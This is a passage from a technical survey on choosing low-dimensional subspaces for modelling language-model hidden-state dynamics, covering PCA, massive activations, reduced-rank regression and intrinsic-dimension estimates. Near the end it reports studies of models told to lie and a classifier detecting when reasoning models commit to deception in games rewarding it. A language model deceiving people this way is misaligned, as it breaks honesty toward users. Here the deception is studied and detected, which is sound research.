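|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on all states pooled | Squared error in reconstructing the states | One set of axes for whole trajectories | Differences between layers or prompts can fill the first components |
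| PCA on each layer | The same error, within one layer | Comparing states at that layer | The axes change from layer to layer |
| Reduced-rank regression | Squared error in predicting the next state | Forecasting | Has more parameters to estimate than PCA followed by regression |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error with a nonlinear map | States that lie on a curved surface | Equally good fits can have different coordinates |
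| Contrast between prompts | The gap between two groups' average states | Testing a specific idea | Omits whatever the researcher did not think to contrast |

Another option is a contrastive encoder, a network that learns to pick out a state's true successor from among other states.

### One set of components or one per layer

PCA chooses the k orthonormal directions V that minimise

$$\sum \|(h-\bar h) - VV^\top(h-\bar h)\|^2,$$

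the squared distance between the states and their projections. The order of the states plays no part in this, so shuffling every trajectory would leave the subspace unchanged.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, objects that PCA forces its directions to be at right angles, whereas the features in a network often overlap. This matters for interpreting individual components but not for prediction, because a linear model makes the same predictions with any set of axes that spans the same subspace.

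The covariance of states pooled from many layers is the average covariance within a layer plus the covariance of the layer means. The second term can be large, since all states may drift in a common direction as they pass through the network. The first principal component then mostly reflects depth, which is the same for every trajectory, so it reveals little about how texts differ. Subtracting each layer's mean before pooling removes the second term.

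Pooling over texts has a similar effect. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), which studies behaviour in multi-round games, warns that PCA on all activations would mix variance from games, layers and conditions and obscure the changes from round to round. The paper instead fits PCA to 64 averaged states at a time, all from one layer and one reasoning setting. Four components explain 61–64% of the variance in these averages. Single games probably need more components, because averaging removes much of the variation between games.

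A separate basis for each layer avoids the pooling problem but makes the fitted equation harder to interpret. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If a state does not change between two layers but the software flips the sign of the first component at the second layer, the fitted coefficient is −1, which looks like an oscillation. Components with nearly equal variance can also swap places or mix. These changes do not affect predictions, but the eigenvalues of a map between two different bases mean little until the researcher has aligned the bases. The persistence baseline must also account for the change of basis. For centred states with coordinates $z_l$ in basis $V_l$, "no change" predicts $V_{l+1}^\top V_l z_l$ at the next layer, not $z_l$.

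Even one fixed basis per layer may be too restrictive. *Reduced Matrix Multiplication* (2026), which describes a way to speed up language models by computing only part of each matrix product, suggests that the most active dimensions vary with the input, the layer and the generation step. The paper calls its explanation heuristic. Its method also selects individual coordinates, so the result does not rule out a fixed subspace whose directions combine several coordinates.

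### A few extreme coordinates

A more serious problem is that massive activations can dominate PCA in many language models. These are enormous values that the early feed-forward layers write into a few coordinates at a few tokens. Those tokens then attract attention from other positions almost regardless of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in the middle layers of ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Even after centring, the first principal component held between 70% of the variance (Gemma 2 9B) and 99.9% (Qwen 2.5 7B).

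The share of variance in the first component depends heavily on the layer. In the 12-layer model Pythia-160M, it was 10% after the first layer, 59% after the third and about 93% from the fourth to the sixth. It was 64% after the last layer but 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it never exceeded about 5%. Two studies of "final-layer states" could therefore get very different subspaces if one recorded the states before normalisation and the other after it.

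When one direction dominates this much, variance explained is no longer informative. If the first component holds a share w of the variance, and a model reconstructs that component almost perfectly but leaves a share u of the total variance unexplained, then it misses about u/(1 − w) of the variance outside the first component. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each state from a few directions in a large dictionary. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

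One-step R² has the same weakness. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes the extreme coordinates as appearing within the first few layers and persisting almost unchanged through the rest of the network. A model that predicted GPT-2's dominant direction perfectly and used the mean for every other direction would score about 0.97 in the middle layers. The problem is smaller for Carson and Reisizadeh's sentence-end states, whose first 40 components account for only about half of the variance.

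### Centring, scaling and filtering

Suppose the states have 1,000 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. Adding 1,000 to the first coordinate at one token in every hundred raises that coordinate's variance to about 9,900, while the other 999 coordinates have a combined variance of 999.

| Treatment | First coordinate's share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Centring only | 91% |
| Centring, then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation | 0.1% |
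| Dividing each state by its length, then centring | 1% |
| Dropping the extreme tokens, then centring | 0.1% |

Centring alone does little because it subtracts the same vector from every state. It would solve the problem if all tokens had the extra 1,000, but here it only moves the ordinary tokens to −10 and the extreme ones to 990.

Dropping tokens works well when the researcher knows which ones to drop. In Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% by leaving out the first position of each text. Doing the same had almost no effect on Qwen 2.5 7B, where the share stayed at 99.7%, or on Pythia-1.4B, where it fell from 96% to 92%. It also failed in Llama when they ran the model without its usual start-of-text token, and the share was still 91%.

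Filtering by length is more general. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of states that were more than five times as long as the median cut the share from 99.7% to 3%. The cutoff needs checking at each layer. In a late layer of the same model, a cutoff of ten times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, but a cutoff of twenty times removed no states. A model fitted to filtered data also has no basis for predicting the states left out, and removing a state from a trajectory also removes the transitions into and out of it.

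Dividing each state by its length keeps all the tokens but makes the dynamics nonlinear. If $h_{t+1} = A h_t$, the next normalised state is $A h_t/\|A h_t\|$, and in general no single matrix maps each normalised state to the next. The researcher must also store or predict the lengths to convert back to the original units.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021), an earlier study of how a few "rogue" coordinates distort similarity scores between words, covers two other remedies. One is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. The other is to subtract the mean and delete the top principal components, with D/100 as the suggested number. For D = 4,096 that is 41 components, about as many as Carson and Reisizadeh kept for their whole model. The components treated as contamination when comparing words may carry most of the signal in a subspace fit.

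Scaling can also make a fit worse. Whitening divides each principal component's coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every component has a variance of 1. In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) fitted linear maps to the way a vision model's activations change when an object in the image moves, turns or grows, using 128 principal components per layer. An earlier version of the work whitened these components, which lowered every score by 0.1 to 0.4. Rescaling the inputs of an unpenalised regression doesn't change its predictions, because the coefficients adjust, but rescaling the outputs changes how much each component's errors count. After whitening, a component that is mostly noise has as much weight in R² as the first component, and ridge regression no longer shrinks it more than the first.

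Serval switched to centring the coordinates and dividing them all by a single number. This leaves PCA and R² unchanged. Its main benefit is making the ridge penalty λ comparable across layers. It doesn't help with extreme coordinates, because their share of the variance stays the same.

Delisle and Tan prefer to handle the dominant direction separately, by subtracting each state's component along it, training the autoencoder on what remains and adding the component back at the end. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this lowered the error outside the first component by 38%. Whitening is not always harmful, since a mild version lowered the same error by 39%, but it also raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value.

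The component has to be restored because the network depends on it. Deleting it from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised the model's next-token loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with its average for that text position brought the loss back to 2.60, so in this model the component acts like a constant at each position. In Qwen 2.5 7B, deletion raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, and the position average only reduced it to 4.44. A researcher fitting dynamics could do the same by giving the dominant direction its own equation and running PCA on the rest. A constant for each position might be enough for Llama, but Qwen would need more. This suggestion is an extrapolation, since Delisle and Tan did not fit dynamics.

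### Directions that predict the next state

Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, give a three-step recipe for reduced-rank regression:

1. Fit the full matrix $\hat A$ by least squares.
2. Run PCA on its predictions $\hat A h_t$, not on the recorded states.
3. Project the output of $\hat A$ onto the first r of these components.

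When there are few samples for the number of dimensions, Wu and Pillow replace least squares with ridge regression.

The obvious shortcut is to skip the PCA and find the matrix of rank r that is closest to $\hat A$, entry by entry. This usually gives a worse model. For centred states, the squared error of any matrix A splits into two parts:

$$\sum\|h_{t+1}-Ah_t\|^2 = \sum\|h_{t+1}-\hat A h_t\|^2 + \sum\|(\hat A-A)h_t\|^2.$$

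The first part is the error of the full fit, which does not depend on A. The second is the difference between the two models' predictions on states that occur. Suppose $\hat A$ multiplies one coordinate by 3 and another by 1, and these coordinates have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, respectively. The closest rank-one matrix keeps the 3 and adds an error of 1² × 1 = 1. Reduced-rank regression keeps the 1 and adds an error of 3² × 0.01 = 0.09.

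Reduced-rank regression is also sensitive to extreme coordinates. It minimises squared error in the next state, so if one coordinate holds 97% of the variance and hardly changes from one state to the next, the first direction would align with it. Predicting the change $h_{t+1}-h_t$ instead mostly fixes this, because such a coordinate contributes almost nothing to the change.

### Constraining the rank during training

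Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, measured the cost of cutting a matrix down after training. They worked with lenses, which translate an activation from the middle of a network into a prediction of its final output. Their lens changes the activation h to

$$h + BAh + b,$$

where A reduces the D coordinates to r numbers and B expands them again, so that BA has rank r at most. The network's own final normalisation and output matrix then turn the result into probabilities for the next token. Training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far these probabilities are from the ones the full network produces.

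For GPT-2 Small, where D = 768, a lens trained without any limit on rank learned a correction to the activation that was not close to low rank. The best rank-64 approximation kept only 59% of the sum of the correction's squared entries. Cutting the correction to rank 64 raised the KL divergence at the final layer by 54%, and projecting it onto a random 64-dimensional subspace raised the divergence more than tenfold. But a lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the unrestricted one. The unrestricted lens's divergence varied between 0.039 and 0.049 over three training runs. This variation could easily explain the 7% gap, but not the 54% increase.

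Truncation keeps the parts of the matrix with the largest entries. Some of these act on activations that the network rarely produces, or change the result in ways that barely affect the output probabilities. The remaining parts were also trained alongside the removed ones and do not adjust to their absence. If the matrix is limited to 64 dimensions throughout training, all 64 go towards reducing the error and can partly make up for what is missing. With squared error, Wu and Pillow's method achieves the same thing after a full fit by truncating the predictions instead of the matrix. KL divergence has no such formula, so the practical solution is to train with the limit in place.

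The rank-64 lens did less well in early layers. Its KL divergence averaged 0.600 over all 12 layers, against 0.543 for the unrestricted lens, and at the first layer the two lenses gave the same most likely token only 57% of the time. Because the term h in the formula passes all 768 coordinates through unchanged, the result concerns the rank of the correction and does not mean that 64 dimensions of the activation are enough to predict the output. A subspace fit also adds a low-rank change to the old state, but its target is the next state instead of the final output.

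### Predicting brain recordings

*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) compares reduced-rank regression with PCA on language-model activations. Paris and Finn used activations from an untrained GPT-2 and five trained language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, to predict the brain activity of people listening to a podcast, films or spoken stories. For each method and rank, they projected the activations onto the subspace, fitted a new ridge regression and tested it on held-out recordings.

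Reduced-rank regression needed only tens of dimensions to come within 1% of its best performance (20 on average for the podcast), while PCA generally needed hundreds. The small supervised subspaces often predicted better than ridge regression on the full activations, which PCA did not achieve. They also transferred between people, since tens of dimensions were still enough for one participant when the directions were learned from all the others.

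This is good evidence that a useful signal can lie mostly outside the leading principal components of a language model's activations. But the signal here is brain activity, which is external to the model, and the experiment does not test whether the same holds for the model's own dynamics. There is reason to expect a smaller gap there. Brain activity need not be related to the directions in which activations vary most, but the next activation has the same coordinates as the current one, and its high-variance directions count most in the squared error.

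### Directions from contrasting prompts

A researcher with a specific question can define the directions by hand. The usual method is to record activations for two groups of prompts and subtract one group's average from the other's. The two averages are farther apart along the resulting direction than along any other.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) followed such directions through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they calculated the direction from false to true statements twice, once with prompts telling the model to be honest and once with prompts telling it to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to diverge around layer 9, and were almost opposite in later layers. The direction between "left" and "right" rotated similarly when the model had to describe a scene from another person's point of view. Yang and colleagues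 measured the angles in the full space, so PCA did not create the effect.

A single "truth" axis taken from honest prompts would therefore have almost the reverse meaning in the late layers of a model told to lie. Recalculating the direction $v_l$ at each layer solves this but complicates the dynamics. The change in the coordinate is

$$v_{l+1}^\top h_{l+1} - v_l^\top h_l = v_{l+1}^\top(h_{l+1}-h_l) + (v_{l+1}-v_l)^\top h_l.$$

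The last term comes only from the movement of the axis, and can be large even if the activation has not changed.

Yang and colleagues followed single prompts along three directions: true against false statements, honest against lying instructions, and successful against failed lies. A simple classifier given these three coordinates at every layer distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was 77% on instructions worded in ways absent from its training data. These results show that the directions separate the groups they were built to separate, but not that the three coordinates determine their own next values, which a model of the dynamics requires. Directions of this kind are not generally at right angles, so a researcher should orthogonalise them before using them as the matrix $V_k$ of a subspace fit.

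The method works poorly when the groups don't differ along a straight line. On questions the model usually got wrong even when it wasn't told to lie, true and false statements separated less cleanly, and in later layers the activations formed curved shapes in the leading components.

### Curved paths in flat subspaces

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100. Although only the mean changed, the activations followed a curved path instead of a straight line.

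The curvature affected the model's output. Sarfati and colleagues took activations for a mean of 300 and added half of the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The predicted distribution became much wider, whereas on a straight path its mean would have moved to 500 and its spread would have stayed the same. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. A classifier trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 also became less accurate the further they moved it along the curve.

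A flat subspace that contains a curve can need many more dimensions than the curve itself. Consider a state that depends on a single angle θ:

$$h = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \dots,\ \cos 20\theta,\ \sin 20\theta).$$

The angle θ alone determines all 40 coordinates of the state, so the local dimension is 1. But if θ is spread evenly around the circle, the coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so PCA needs 38 components to explain 95% of the variance. *The Geometry of Thought* measures how tangled a set of reasoning trajectories is using the ratio between the number of components needed for 95% of the variance and an estimate of the local dimension.

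The extra dimensions can make the dynamics simpler. If θ increases by the same amount at every step, each pair of coordinates rotates by a fixed angle, so the motion is exactly linear. Each pair's future also depends only on its own current values, so even a pair with only 5% of the variance can be predicted perfectly from those values. This is no longer true in general if θ speeds up and slows down.

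Trajectories may also leave the curve. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Activations for different standard deviations lie along a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first, so a subspace fitted only to settled states with a standard deviation of 100 could miss much of the transition. The data used to choose a subspace should therefore include states from the transition. These experiments used lists of numbers, and ordinary text rarely offers a variable so easy to control.

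### Autoencoders

An autoencoder can represent a curve with fewer numbers than PCA. It trains an encoder e and a decoder d to minimise

$$\sum\|h-d(e(h))\|^2.$$

If an autoencoder's encoder and decoder are both linear, its best solution is the PCA subspace. A nonlinear autoencoder can fit curved data, like the one Fernando and Guitchounts use to compress each state to two numbers. As with PCA, the objective is squared reconstruction error. It doesn't account for the next state, and extreme coordinates distort the fit.

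The coordinates are also not unique. If one autoencoder describes a curve by a number z, another can use z³ with a matching decoder and have exactly the same reconstruction error. If z increases by 1 at each step, the motion follows a linear rule in z but a nonlinear one in z³, and comparing reconstruction errors gives no reason to prefer z.

The dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns can similarly depend on its random starting values. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different starting values. Of the 50 dictionary entries that mattered most to the model's predictions, 47 on average had no close match in another run. The runs had built the dominant direction from different sets of entries. A penalty on large coefficients raised the share of matching entries from 6% to 95% with almost no loss of accuracy. Even a stable dictionary doesn't give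 one low-dimensional subspace shared by all states, because each state uses its own 64 of the roughly 3,000 entries, and the selection can change from one step to the next.

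## Choosing the number of dimensions

Carson and Reisizadeh kept 40 dimensions for their sentence-end states, while Sarfati and colleagues kept 256 for GPT-2. The gap comes partly from the different models and kinds of trajectory, but the criterion for choosing k also matters because the common criteria measure different things.

| Criterion | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Variance explained | How many directions account for most of the spread of the states? |
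| Held-out prediction error | How many directions give the best forecasts with the data available? |
| BIC | How many directions improve the fit by more than the penalty for their parameters? |
| Change in the network's output | How many directions does the network need to make the same predictions? |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many independent numbers locate a state among its neighbours? |

To measure the change in output, a researcher replaces a state with its projection onto the subspace, runs the rest of the network and compares the new token probabilities with the original ones.

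### One data set, five answers

In this example, a state has six uncorrelated coordinates in descending order of variance, so they are the principal components. Each coordinate's next value is a multiple of its current value plus Gaussian noise. A coordinate's "predictable share" is the fraction of its variance that its previous value explains. A researcher has 100 independent transitions, fits a k × k matrix to the first k coordinates by least squares, and predicts the mean for each remaining coordinate. The network's score for one token is $x_1 + 10x_4$.

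| k | Variance of coordinate k | Predictable share | Total variance explained | Held-out squared error | BIC above its minimum | Variance of the token's score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.90 | 80% | 28.1 | 81 | 21% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.60 | 90% | 22.2 | 0 | 21% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.10 | 95% | 22.0 | 7 | 21% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.20 | 98% | 21.7 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 99.5% | 21.6 | 13 | 100% |
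| 6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 100% | 21.8 | 42 | 100% |

BIC selects two dimensions. A third would add five entries to the matrix, raising the penalty by 5 × ln 100 ≈ 23 but improving the fit term by only about 16. A 95% variance threshold selects three. The token's score requires four, because it depends heavily on a coordinate with 3% of the variance. Held-out error is lowest at five. The intrinsic dimension is six, because all six coordinates vary independently.

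With 1,000 transitions, both BIC and held-out error would select six dimensions, while the variance threshold would still select three. A variance threshold does not account for how much data there is to estimate the dynamics.

Held-out scores are comparable across values of k only if they cover the same coordinates. If the researcher computes R² over just the kept coordinates, it is highest at k = 1, where it is 0.90, and falls as less predictable coordinates are added. The error in the table covers all six coordinates at every k. It changes by less than 2% between k = 3 and k = 5, so a researcher who wanted a simple model could reasonably stop at three. Held-out error over a fixed set of coordinates is the natural criterion for forecasting. A check on the network's output is worth adding if the fitted model is meant to explain that output.

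Variance thresholds are popular because they need no model of the dynamics, but they are easy to overinterpret. Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, use an 85% threshold to test whether trajectories lie near a low-dimensional surface. They generated 100-token continuations with six models, and all 1,080 runs met the threshold. Their algorithm keeps as many components as it needs to reach 85%, so no run could fail if the test followed the same rule. The length of the text also limits the number of dimensions, since 100 states have at most 99 principal components after centring, whatever the model. Their finding that three components held 81.3% of the variance of the pooled trajectories is more informative, although a few extreme coordinates could produce a similar figure.

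### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a curved sheet has 2, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. Most estimators use how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the states are spread evenly over a small region of a d-dimensional surface, the number within distance r of a given state grows in proportion to $r^d$.

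The TwoNN estimator uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in a d-dimensional ball of that radius. The chance that it lies within $r_2/t$ is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, $t^{-d}$. The ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ therefore exceeds t with probability $t^{-d}$, and the average of log μ is 1/d. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting estimate for n states:

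$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}$$

In two dimensions, log μ averages 0.5, so a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 65% farther away than its nearest, compared with only about 5% in 20 dimensions.

The Levina–Bickel estimator compares the distances to more neighbours, often 10 or 20, and gives a separate value for each state, so the overall estimate depends on how a researcher combines these values. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes a correction by MacKay and Ghahramani that averages the inverses of the local dimensions and then inverts the result. If half the states have a local dimension of 5 and half have 20, this gives 8, compared with 12.5 for a plain average. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the corrected version on states from 50 maths questions, with up to 30 generated tokens each. *The Geometry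 of Thought* takes the median of the local values instead, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

High dimensions also require many states. In $d$ dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbouring states takes $2^d$ times as many, or about a million times as many when $d$ is 20. With only a few thousand states, neighbours may be so far apart that the surface curves between them.

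The estimated dimension may also change between layers because of how the states spread apart, even if the number of things they encode stays the same. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) shows that the distances to near and far neighbours both grow through a language model, by similar amounts in the early layers. If two distances of 1.0 and 1.5 each increase by 2, their ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.17, and the formula gives a higher dimension. In later layers the farther neighbours move away slightly faster, and the estimates drop a little.

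### Why a low estimate does not justify a small k

*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) uses both PCA and TwoNN, because PCA measures how far the whole set of states concentrates in a flat subspace, while TwoNN measures the set's local dimension. The two estimates can differ widely. For example, the state in the previous section depended on a single angle but needed 38 principal components to capture 95% of its variance. A low intrinsic dimension is a reason to try an autoencoder, but it does not determine how many principal components a linear model needs, or how many numbers are enough to predict the next state, which also depends on the earlier text.

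### Measurements on reasoning trajectories

*The Geometry of Thought* compares Llama 3 8B (D = 4,096) with Llama 3.1 70B (D = 8,192) on four kinds of task: classifying US Supreme Court opinions, school maths problems, graduate-level science questions and programming exercises. The models generated up to 512 tokens per answer, always choosing the most probable next token. The main measure is the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the final-layer state at the last token of the prompt. The paper also gives the ratio of this number to the median number within a single answer. The last two columns below show that median, calculated by dividing the main measure by the ratio.

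| Task | Prompts | Start states, 8B | Start states, 70B | One answer, 8B | One answer, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 | 51 | about 280 |
| Maths | 7,473 | 501 | 501 | 51 | 51 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 | 51 | about 228 |
| Code | 164 | 115 | 92 | about 103 | about 84 |

The number of components within one legal answer is more than five times as high in the larger model, which accounts for most of the fall in the ratio from 9.82 to 0.98. On these figures, a researcher modelling individual legal answers would need a larger subspace for the larger model. The paper describes the fall in the ratio as an untangling, and the drop from 501 to 274 as a "crystallization" of legal reasoning in the larger model. But the drop is in the number of components for the start states, which show how much prompts differ from each other, not how a state moves during an answer.

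The repeated values may also come from a limit on how many components the software computed. Software that computes only 500 components and never reaches 95% could easily report 501, and a limit of 50 would give 51. If so, the maths results show only that both models need more than 500 components, not that size makes no difference. The low numbers for code have a simpler partial explanation, which is that 164 prompts can give at most 163 components.

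The Levina–Bickel estimate, again computed on the start states and using 10 neighbours, was between 15 and 25 for every task and both models. For maths, this is at least 20 times smaller than the number of principal components, a gap that curvature can produce. The estimate also barely differs between tasks whose PCA dimensions differ fivefold, so it would be a poor guide to choosing k here.

In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of model states during answer generation. They used open models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and questions from a miscellaneous section of a general-knowledge exam benchmark. For each question and layer, they computed local estimates across the states at successive generated tokens, using 20 neighbours, and averaged them. The estimates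 fell with depth and often ended below ten. They fell more slowly and less steadily in older and weaker models, but low values appeared at every model size. A lower dimension did not reliably go with better reasoning scores.

They also estimated the dimension of each model's vocabulary embeddings and found it close to D, which they take as evidence that the low dimension arises during reasoning. But a vocabulary has more than 100,000 entries covering every topic, while an answer addresses one question, so the embeddings of the tokens in that answer would be a fairer comparison. As one control, they shuffled the order of tokens in each trajectory, and they report that their controls did not reproduce the compact structure. The shuffling control is hard to interpret because the distances between recorded states don't depend on their order, so it can only have had an effect if they ran the model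 again on shuffled text.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues added 13 types of question one at a time, and the estimated dimension rose as the questions became more varied. A subspace chosen using one type of question may therefore be too small for a broader set.

Jaca and colleagues used the correlation dimension, which measures how quickly the share of pairs of states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other grows with $\varepsilon$. If that share grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^{D_2}$ at small distances, the dimension is $D_2$. They applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with D = 1,536. In the first layer the states behaved like random vectors, apart from repeated tokens, which gave identical states. In the last layer the dimension was orders of magnitude below D. They give no single value because the exponent depends on how they measure distance.

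The low-dimensional pattern in the last layer appeared when the model always chose the most probable token, but it did not hold when the model sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which allows less probable tokens. Ma and colleagues found low dimensions when sampling at 0.7. The two results are hard to reconcile, though Ma and colleagues used a different estimator and other models. Researchers should choose k using text generated with the same settings as the text their dynamics model will describe.

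Both studies found lower dimensions in later layers, but this is not a general rule. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports that the estimated dimension rose from a moderate value at the start to a peak in the middle layers in all six of its models. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) also reports a peak in the middle, across 58 models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. That paper applied PCA to activations inside the feed-forward blocks, not to the residual stream. It also tested the measurements in distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. For all four of the larger models tested, dividing a fixed budget between layers according to their PCA dimension worked better than dividing it equally, and reversing the allocation worked worst. This gives some support for choosing k separately at each layer,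 although the researcher then has to handle a change of basis between layers.

### One subspace for all texts

Using a single value of k also assumes that different texts use roughly the same directions. An early test by the pseudonymous researcher tailcalled (2024), *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, gave a discouraging result. tailcalled recorded Llama 3 8B's states for a short text at all layers and tokens and ranked the directions by how much of the states' squared length lay along them. tailcalled then ran the model again, allowing each layer to add to the residual stream only along the first n directions, to find the smallest n at which the text was as probable as in the original model. A repetitive passage about the meaning of life required 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions.

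The passage has only about 70 tokens, so its states at 32 layers span at most about 2,300 dimensions, and the model needed most of them. The test is strict because it restricts every layer at once and requires the full original probability. Even so, matching that probability did not preserve the model's abilities. The new text it generated within this subspace was on topic but ungrammatical.

tailcalled next compared the subspaces of four texts. Two random subspaces of 1,886 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space should overlap by about 1,886²/4,096 = 868 dimensions. The measured overlaps matched the prediction for random subspaces to within about 1%. Across 1,291 texts that the model generated without a prompt, even the least-used direction belonged to the subspaces of about half the texts. If texts really use unrelated subspaces, a global basis would suit none of them well.

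However, this doesn't follow for a basis of a few dozen dimensions. Suppose all texts shared the same 40 leading directions and the other 1,846 were random. The expected overlap would be 40 + 1,846²/4,056 = 880, only 1.4% more than with no shared directions. The experiment could barely detect a shared subspace of the size that Carson and Reisizadeh use. tailcalled presents the work as a null result from a few days of experiments, and notes that pooling all layers might have obscured structure specific to each layer.

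Later studies address the question only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues found that three components held 81.3% of the pooled variance, which suggests a shared core. When Ma and colleagues added new question types, the dimension rose, which suggests that varied texts use extra directions. In *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, a summary measure of how dimension varies across layers barely changed when the text switched from English to Chinese. This does not show that the two languages share a subspace, because subspaces of the same dimension can point in different directions.

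A direct test would be to fit a global basis and a text-specific basis of the same size, then compare their prediction errors on a part of the text that neither fit used. The text-specific basis has to be fitted to the beginning of the text, because the model has to predict the later states. With k = 40 and only a few dozen earlier states, the text-specific basis could easily have a larger error than the global basis even if the text has its own directions.

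### Raw activations and principal components in a deception detector

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) compared raw activations with principal components for detecting when a model commits to deception. They placed four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in five settings that reward deception, including a card game with bluffing and the sale of a used car. They generated 50 continuations after each selected sentence of a model's reasoning and measured the share that ended in deception. They labelled a sentence a deceptive commitment if it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points, and an honest commitment if it lowered the share by more than 30 points.

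They trained a classifier built from decision trees to recognise these sentences from the final-layer state at the end of each sentence. Its input was either all the raw coordinates or the first 64, 128 or 256 principal components, and 128 components worked best of the three. They trained on four settings and tested on the fifth, then repeated this with only one training setting. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen commitment above a randomly chosen other sentence, so guessing gives 0.5. The table averages the published scores over the four models.

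| Type of commitment | Training settings | Raw activations | 128 components | Models on which raw did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Four | 0.679 | 0.666 | 3 of 4 |
| Deceptive | One | 0.617 | 0.616 | 1 of 4 |
| Honest | Four | 0.647 | 0.637 | 2 of 4 |
| Honest | One | 0.590 | 0.576 | 4 of 4 |

Raw activations did slightly better on average than the PCA versions, but many of the differences for individual models are no larger than the standard errors. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that PCA weakens a signal carried by sparse or extreme directions. For deceptive commitments with one training setting, they describe the PCA versions as slightly weaker overall, although the PCA versions did better on three of the four models.

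The type of classifier may explain part of the gap. A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time, so rotating the axes can change its accuracy even if no information is lost. Giving the classifier all the principal components would separate the effect of rotation from the effect of dropping dimensions.

A model of the dynamics may not need the full space even if a detector works much better on raw activations, because the detector predicts only one label and a single direction can be enough for that. In the six-coordinate example, if the label depended only on the sixth coordinate, a detector limited to the first five would do no better than chance, but the forecasts would still be most accurate without the sixth. A detector can also work well on a coordinate whose next value depends almost entirely on directions outside the subspace, because it doesn't have to predict that value.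 Merrill and Srivastava also gave the classifier the change in the principal components since the previous sentence. For deceptive commitments with four training settings, this did worse than the current components on three models and equally well on the fourth, so a detector's accuracy may depend mostly on the current state rather than its latest change.

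## Fitting the change from layer to layer

A model of how states change across layers needs a rule that turns the state at one layer into the state at the next. Most researchers fit this rule by regression on pairs of successive states. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati and colleagues instead built a rule from the shape of the set of states at each layer, without using the pairs.

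### A map that rotates and stretches

*Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and hidden states of dimension D = 1,024. It cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token passages, ran typically 3,000 to 14,000 of them through the model, and recorded the last token's state after each layer. The trajectories formed a bundle around a common path.

At each layer they computed a singular value decomposition (SVD), which is PCA without subtracting the mean. If the columns of $M_t$ are the states at layer t, the SVD is

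$$M_t = U_t \Sigma_t V_t^\top.$$

The columns of $U_t$ are perpendicular directions, in descending order of how far the states extend along them. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma_t$ holds those extents, and column $i$ of $V_t$ lists the passages' coordinates along direction $i$, scaled so that the column has length 1.

To choose the number of dimensions, they kept only the first K directions after each layer and compared the final token probabilities with the original ones. With K = 256, the KL divergence between the two was about 10% of that between unrelated passages. They conclude that the trajectories have about 256 dimensions that matter for predicting the next token, though 10% is a lenient standard.

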